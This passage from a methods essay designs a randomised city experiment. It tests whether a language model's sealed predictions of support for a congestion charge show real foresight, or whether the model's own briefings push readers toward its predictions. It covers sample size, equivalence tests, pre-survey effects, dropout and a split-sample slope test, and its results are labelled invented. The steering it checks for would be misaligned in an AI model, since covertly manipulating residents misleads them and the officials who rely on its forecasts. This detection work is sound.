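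The city could ask outsiders with no stake in the charge what both texts omit, as with the librarians' and the model's briefings. The researcher would then add the parking tax to the briefings of a random half of the residents who read both cases. If support is 52% without the extra paragraph and 44% with it, the omission raised support by eight points. The outsiders also have to decide what is relevant, so they face some of the same choices as a neutral writer. But adding to two existing cases is easier than writing a balanced briefing from scratch, and the experiment can measure the effect of each addition.

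Some disputes also don't divide neatly into two sides. Some residents want the charge with an exemption for carers, others would accept it only if the money pays for buses, and a few want a much higher charge. Inviting more parties to write briefings allows these positions to be included, though someone still has to choose the parties. It also makes the gap between the highest and lowest results harder to interpret. With four parties and 300 readers for each briefing, that gap would average about six points even if all four briefings had the same effect.

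Equal space causes a different problem when the evidence is lopsided. If traffic fell in 19 of 20 similar cities after they introduced a charge, giving each side two pages on whether charges reduce traffic would make the question look open. Debate doesn't fully prevent this. In Rahman and colleagues' study, the false answer got as much space as the true one, and 30% of final judgments were wrong. The sides could instead sign a joint statement of the facts they accept, and the arbiter could describe the weight of evidence on the rest. Each side would then use its two pages to argue whether less traffic is worth £8 a day to the people who pay it, which the evidence can't settle.

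### Why the predictions still have to come first

The three percentages for the charge show how strongly endorsement depends on information, but not whether a model foresaw anything. A researcher who chose which result to compare a forecast with after seeing all three could make almost any prediction look reasonable, because every number from 35 to 70 is within nine points of at least one of them.

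A sealed prediction for each condition removes that choice and is a harder test for the model. Suppose the model is given both final texts and predicts 66% support after the case for the charge, 58% after the case against and 62% after both. The actual results are 70%, 35% and 52%. The first prediction is four points off, but the three predictions span 8 points, while the results span 35. The model badly underestimates the effect of the chamber's arguments, which a single prediction of 62% would not have revealed.

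Those are foresight errors only if people wrote both cases without the model's help. If the model drafted the campaign's case in favor, the results from residents who read that case, alone or with the chamber's, no longer test its foresight. The city could then test the model's foresight only on residents who read just the chamber's case.

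## How would these controls be combined in one experiment?

Suppose the city wants to test the model before relying on its predictions about local policy. The experiment below is an illustration with invented results. It uses a large sample for the congestion charge, where the city needs a precise answer, and smaller samples for 40 other policy questions, to measure how well the model predicts in general.

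### The procedure

1. The librarians and the model each write two pages on the charge. The air-quality campaign and the chamber of commerce write one page each, so that residents who read both sides spend about as long reading as everyone else. The human writers have no access to a language model.
2. The researcher freezes the texts, shows them to the model and asks what percentage of residents will support the charge in each arm. A third party holds the sealed predictions and the analysis plan.
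3. Residents answer a pre-survey, which includes the question about the charge among unrelated ones. A lottery then assigns them to get no new information, the librarians' briefing, the model's briefing or both sides' briefings.
4. Residents in all four arms think about the charge for a day, then answer the same question again.
5. A fresh sample of residents skips the pre-survey. A lottery gives half of them the librarians' briefing and half the model's.
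6. Four weeks later, everyone answers once more.

All the briefings carry the same statement about who commissioned them. Residents learn who wrote theirs after the last survey, so the city should avoid holding a vote on the charge during those four weeks. No residents read only one side's case, so the experiment can't measure the range across briefings. Adding an arm for each side would take another 3,420 readers.

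*Designing Information Provision Experiments* (Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart, 2023) reviews economics experiments that vary what people know. It distinguishes passive control groups, which get no information, from active ones, which get different information. An active control is better for comparing contents because reading anything about the charge may make residents pay more attention to it, and with an active control both groups read something. The city's experiment has both kinds of control, and the residents who read the librarians' text are the active control for those who read the model's.

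| Arm | Sealed prediction (%) | Support (%) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new information | 47 | 45 | +2 |
| Librarians' briefing | 62 | 50 | +12 |
| Model's briefing | 63 | 61 | +2 |
| Both sides' briefings | 60 | 52 | +8 |

In the pre-survey, 46% supported the charge, so a day's thought without new information changed little. The model predicted that its own briefing would raise support by one point more than the librarians' would, but the actual difference was 11 points, so it didn't foresee its own influence. Support after both sides' briefings was within two points of support after the librarians' briefing, which makes it less likely that something odd about the librarians' text caused the 11-point difference.

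### How many readers does each arm need?

*Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment* gives the standard formula for comparing two equal groups:

n per arm = 2σ²(z₁ + z₂)² ÷ δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the answers, δ is the difference the researcher wants to detect, and z₁ and z₂ depend on the chosen error rates. For a yes-or-no question with support near 50%, σ is about 0.5. For a two-sided 5% test, z₁ is 1.96. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of size δ, z₂ is 0.84. Detecting a difference of 5 percentage points (δ = 0.05) therefore takes about 1,570 readers per arm.

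If the city finds no significant difference, it still can't conclude that the model has no influence, because the sample may have been too small to detect it. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and almost all of them based that claim on a non-significant result.

No experiment can show that a difference is exactly zero, so the city first decides how large a difference would matter, say 5 points in either direction. It then runs two one-sided tests, one against the possibility that the model's briefing raises support by at least 5 points relative to the librarians', and one against the possibility that it lowers support by at least 5 points. If the city can reject both possibilities at the 5% level, it can treat the briefings as equivalent for its purposes. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence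 interval for the difference lies between −5 and +5 points.

A difference of five percentage points near 50% support is 0.1 standard deviations. Lakens gives 1,713 people per group for a bound of that size at 80% power, assuming the true difference is zero. If the true difference were two points, the city would need more readers.

With about 1,710 readers in each arm, the standard error of the difference is 1.7 points, and the possible conclusions are as follows.

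| Measured difference, up or down | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Less than 2.2 points | Equivalent within 5 points |
| 2.2 to 3.3 points | Undetermined |
| More than 3.3 points | Different from zero |

A measured difference of 4 points would be significant, but the true difference could be too small to matter to the city. In a much larger experiment, a difference could be both significant and too small to matter. With 300 readers per arm, the 90% interval extends 6.7 points either side of the estimate, so even a measured difference of zero could not show equivalence.

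These figures treat the two texts as fixed, which suits a city that will publish one of them.

### Does the pre-survey change later answers?

Adjusting for each resident's earlier answer removes much of the variation between people that is unrelated to the briefing. If earlier and later answers correlate at ρ, this adjustment multiplies the required sample by 1 − ρ². A correlation of 0.7 would reduce the required sample from 1,570 to about 800.

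The researcher should make this adjustment instead of simply subtracting each resident's earlier answer from the later one. Clifton, Birks and Clifton (2018) explain in *Comparing different ways of calculating sample size for two independent means* that the required sample depends on which analysis the researcher uses. Simple subtraction would require about 940 readers here. A correlation of 0.7 is also fairly high for a yes-or-no question. If opinion is evenly split both times, it means 85% of residents give the same answer twice.

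The pre-survey may also change the result, an effect psychologists call pretest sensitisation. Residents who have just said they oppose the charge may want to seem consistent, or may guess what the researcher is studying. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, compared designs with and without an earlier question in six studies. The results tended to be the same, and the authors encouraged researchers to ask first.

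Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) ran a larger test in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, with six experiments in each of three samples and 13,163 US adults in total. They randomised whether people answered the outcome question before the treatment as well as after it. Asking beforehand modestly reduced the measured effects, by 20% on average (95% interval 11.5% to 28.5%). In the experiment most like a briefing, some participants learned that foreign aid takes about 1% of the federal budget. In the sample recruited by probability methods, this raised support for aid by 8.9 points out of 100 when the researchers asked only afterwards, and by 6.5 points when they also asked before. The difference between these two effects was not significant, but the estimated effect was smaller with a pre-survey in all three samples.

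Jordan and colleagues still recommend asking first in most studies because it improves precision. Asking first cut standard errors by 31% to 48% in their three experiments that compared separate groups. A correlation of 0.7 would cut them by 29%, so the city's assumption is plausible, although their participants answered both times within one survey and the city's residents wait a day. Putting more questions between the two measurements didn't reduce the problem and, if anything, made the effects slightly smaller.

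The next table shows how the shrinkage changes the required sample. If a true difference of 5 points appears as 4, the researcher needs a sample large enough to detect 4 points. To show equivalence within 5 points, the researcher has to rule out measured differences of 4 points or more.

| Readers needed per arm | No pre-survey | Pre-survey, no shrinkage | Pre-survey, 20% shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
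| To detect a 5-point difference | 1,570 | 800 | 1,250 |
| To show equivalence within 5 points | 1,710 | 870 | 1,360 |

If the pre-survey shrinks the effect by 20%, it reduces the number of people needed only if its correlation with the outcome is above 0.6. The city recruits enough people for 1,710 to finish in each arm, so its conclusions don't depend on a high correlation.

Haaland and colleagues mention asking the question in a different format the first time as a possible remedy. But the city needs the same question both times, because it also uses the pre-survey as its no-change forecast.

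#### What the fresh sample can show

In the fresh sample, 49% of the librarians' readers and 62% of the model's readers support the charge. The influence is therefore 13 points without a pre-survey, compared with 11 points with one. The reduction is about what Jordan and colleagues' results would suggest, but it could easily be chance. With 1,570 fresh readers in each arm, the difference between the two estimates has a standard error of about 2.2 points. The check has 80% power only if the pre-survey changes the influence by at least about six points. Detecting a 20% reduction in a 13-point influence would take at least 5,800 fresh readers per arm, however large the main sample.

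It would therefore be a mistake to treat a pre-survey effect as zero because a test for it found nothing significant. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, study a similar practice in experiments where each person receives two treatments in turn. Researchers often test whether the first treatment affects answers after the second, and combine the two rounds of data if the test finds nothing. Liu and Zhang show that, under mild conditions, this test has less power than the test of the treatment itself, and that the resulting confidence intervals are typically too narrow. They also created an artificial effect in a real dataset by subtracting 0.20 points on a three-point scale from one group's second answers, and the test didn't detect it.

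Liu and Zhang recommend giving a substantive reason for the assumption and reporting how large a violation would overturn the conclusion. The city can do the same. Its estimate of 11 points would remain well above zero even if the pre-survey had exaggerated the influence by half, so the finding that the model influenced its readers would hold. A finding of equivalence would be less secure, because shrinkage makes briefings look more alike than they are. The pre-survey can't have affected the estimate from the fresh sample, and the city should report that estimate whether or not the two differ significantly.

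### Dropout and the later survey

Suppose 95% of residents assigned to the librarians' briefing finish the main survey, compared with 92% of those assigned to the model's. The researcher then needs about 1,860 residents per arm at the start to have at least 1,710 left in each. Everyone who answers stays in the analysis under their assigned briefing, even if they stopped reading it halfway, because dropping them would mean the groups were no longer formed by lottery alone.

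The difference in dropout could account for some of the 11 points. The influence could be anywhere from 3.6 to 16.6 points, where the extremes assume that every missing resident in one arm supports the charge and every missing resident in the other opposes it. The range narrows if the researcher assumes that anyone who would finish after the model's briefing would also finish after the librarians'. The librarians' arm then contains extra finishers, about 3% of the total. Removing that many supporters from the arm, or that many opponents instead, gives an influence between 9.4 and 12.6 points. Neither range includes sampling error. The pre-survey also shows whether the people who left had mostly supported or opposed the charge.

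The survey four weeks later shows whether the influence lasts. Haaland and colleagues report that follow-up surveys usually take place one to eight weeks after people receive the information. A longer wait tests persistence better, but fewer people return. A delay also makes residents less likely to answer a certain way because the topic is fresh in their minds or they remember their previous answer.

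If 70% return, each arm has about 1,200 people, enough to detect a difference of 5.7 points with 80% power. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, about 40% of a conversation's effect remained after a month. If the 11-point difference faded as much, to 4.4 points, the city would have only about a 58% chance of detecting it. Raising that to 80% would require about 2,900 people per arm in the main survey. Dropout is also more serious here. With 30% missing from each arm, the extreme assumptions about missing residents give a range 60 points wide, so the city must use the pre-survey to judge whether those who returned resemble those who didn't.

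### Why 40 more questions?

An experiment with ten thousand residents can establish what happened with one charge and two texts, but it can't show how the model would do on other questions, such as library hours or school catchments. The number of questions tested limits any conclusion about other questions, just as the number of residents limits a conclusion about the charge.

For each of the other 40 questions, the city assigns 300 people to each of the four arms. If each resident answers four unrelated questions, with a separate lottery for each, these 40 questions require 12,000 people. The whole experiment needs about 22,000, not counting dropout. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited more than three times as many, though not from a single city.

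Suppose the model's true influence varies from question to question with a standard deviation of six points. With 40 questions and 300 readers per arm for each question, the standard error of its average influence is 1.15 points. Doubling the number of readers for each question reduces this to 1.05, while doubling the number of questions reduces it to 0.81 with the same total number of readers. The extra questions need more briefings, which take more of the librarians' time.

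Related questions provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. Hewitt and colleagues tested 65 proposals from only 12 topics, and eight of the proposals were about alternative energy sources. If true influence had a correlation of 0.5 between proposals on the same topic, the 65 would provide about as much information as 20 unrelated proposals. The city should therefore choose questions from many topics, ideally at random from a list of decisions it faces. If it picked only questions on which a model seemed likely to be biased, it would learn little about the rest.

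### Scoring the predictions

The researcher scores each prediction for the librarians' arm by its squared error. But the survey only estimates H, so even a perfect prediction would seem to miss by a few points. On average,

measured squared error = true squared error + sampling variance of H

Near 50% support, the sampling variance in squared percentage points is 2,500 divided by the number of readers. With 300 readers, it is 8.3. For the charge, with 1,710 readers, it is 1.5, which is very small compared with a squared error of 144.

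Suppose the mean squared error across the 40 questions is 24.3 for the model and 33.3 for the no-change forecast. Subtracting the 8.3 due to noise from each leaves 16 and 25. The model's skill score rises from 0.27 to 0.36, because noise had added the same amount to both errors and made the two forecasts look more alike. The corrected figure for a single question can be negative, so the researcher should apply the correction to the average and not round negative values up to zero.

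The no-change forecast should come from the pre-survey answers of residents in the other three arms. If it came from the librarians' arm, and that arm happened to contain too many supporters, measured support would be too high in both the pre-survey and the later survey, and the forecast would look more accurate than it is. The researcher should also calculate the uncertainty of the skill score by resampling whole questions, because a few unusual questions could account for most of the difference between the forecasts.

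### Testing for influence towards the prediction

On the charge, the model predicted too much support and its briefing raised support. To find out whether its briefings generally move people towards its predictions, the researcher fits a line across questions:

M − H = a + b(P − H)

P is the model's sealed prediction for the librarians' arm. If b is 0, the model's influence is unrelated to its foresight error. If b is 1 and a is 0, the model's briefings bring readers all the way to its predictions. A general slant appears in a if the researcher words all the questions so that a higher number means the same thing, such as more support for public spending.

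H is subtracted on both sides, which alone can produce a positive slope. Suppose the librarians' sample on one question happens to contain too few supporters, so H is two points too low. Then P − H and M − H are both two points too high. Over many questions, such errors make the two quantities rise and fall together even if the model has no tendency to move people towards its predictions. Clifton and Clifton (2019), in *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score*, describe a related problem in medical trials. A patient's change from a baseline score is always correlated with the baseline, usually negatively, because the change is calculated by subtracting the baseline.

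The size of the bias follows from the variances. If e is the chance error in H, the researcher observes P − H − e and M − H − e, plus an unrelated error in M. Their covariance is

cov(M − H, P − H) + var(e)

If true influence is unrelated to true foresight error, the first term is zero and the expected slope is approximately

b = var(e) ÷ [var(P − H) + var(e)]

In the example, the model's corrected mean squared error is 16. If its errors average zero, 16 is also the variance of P − H, so the expected slope is 8.3 ÷ 24.3, or 0.34. A city that didn't know about this bias could conclude that the briefings bring readers about a third of the way to the predictions when they have no such tendency.

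The solution is to estimate H twice. The researcher randomly splits the librarians' 300 readers into halves, then uses one half's result (H₁) to calculate influence and the other's (H₂) to calculate foresight error. The two estimates come from different people, so their chance errors are unrelated and the false association disappears.

Splitting creates a smaller problem, because noise in H₂ pulls any real slope towards zero. With 150 readers in each half, a true slope of 1 would appear as about 0.49. Dividing by the covariance between the two versions of the foresight error corrects for this:

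b = cov(M − H₁, P − H₂) ÷ cov(P − H₁, P − H₂)

The researcher then swaps the halves, repeats the calculation over many random splits and averages the results.

Even the corrected test needs many questions. If influence also varies by six points for reasons unrelated to the predictions, the margin of error on b with 40 questions is about ±0.7. That is small enough to detect a slope near 1, but detecting a slope of 0.5 would take roughly 160 questions. Adding readers would reduce that number, but even with unlimited readers on every question, the researcher would need about 70 questions.

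#### What a positive slope leaves open

A positive slope doesn't show that the model wrote its briefings to fit its predictions. Suppose the model knows of a sound study in which a similar charge reduced hospital admissions for asthma. It predicts high support because of the study and also includes the study in its briefing, where readers find it persuasive. The librarians never found the study, so H stays low. P − H and M − H are then both positive because of a relevant fact that residents would probably want to know.

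The city can test this by adding the study to the librarians' briefing for another random group. If support rises from 50% to 60%, the study explains most of the model's influence, and the city should probably improve the librarians' briefing rather than distrust the model's. The model's prediction for the original briefing is still 12 points off. The model had read that briefing before making the prediction, so it should have allowed for what readers wouldn't learn. The randomised-target test varies only a supplied forecast, so it can't show why the model's own forecasts and briefings agree.

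### What different results would mean

In this table, "close" means within the 5-point bound after allowing for sampling error.

| Result | What the city can conclude |
|---|---|
| P close to H, M equivalent to H | The model foresaw the endorsement, and its briefing had no average influence of 5 points or more. Individual residents may still have changed their minds in opposite directions. |
| P close to H, M different from H | The model has foresight on this question, but its briefing influences people. The city can use the prediction and have someone else write the briefing. |
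| P far from H, P close to M | The apparent accuracy came from influence. One question can't show whether this is a general tendency. |
| P far from H, M equivalent to H | The model predicted badly, and its briefing did not hide the error. |
| M neither different from H nor equivalent to it | The experiment was too small to settle whether the briefing had an influence that matters. |
| Skill score near or below zero across questions | The city has no evidence that the model predicts reflection better than an ordinary survey does. |
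| a clearly above or below zero, b near zero with a narrow interval | The briefings have a general slant that doesn't follow the predictions. |
| b clearly positive after splitting H | The briefings tend to move people towards the predictions. The cause may be steering, a shared slant or sound information that the librarians left out. |
| M different from H at first, equivalent after four weeks | The influence mostly faded, but it could still affect a vote held soon after people read the briefing. |
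| M − H clearly different in the fresh sample | The pre-survey changed the influence. The fresh sample is the better guide to residents whom nobody asks beforehand. |
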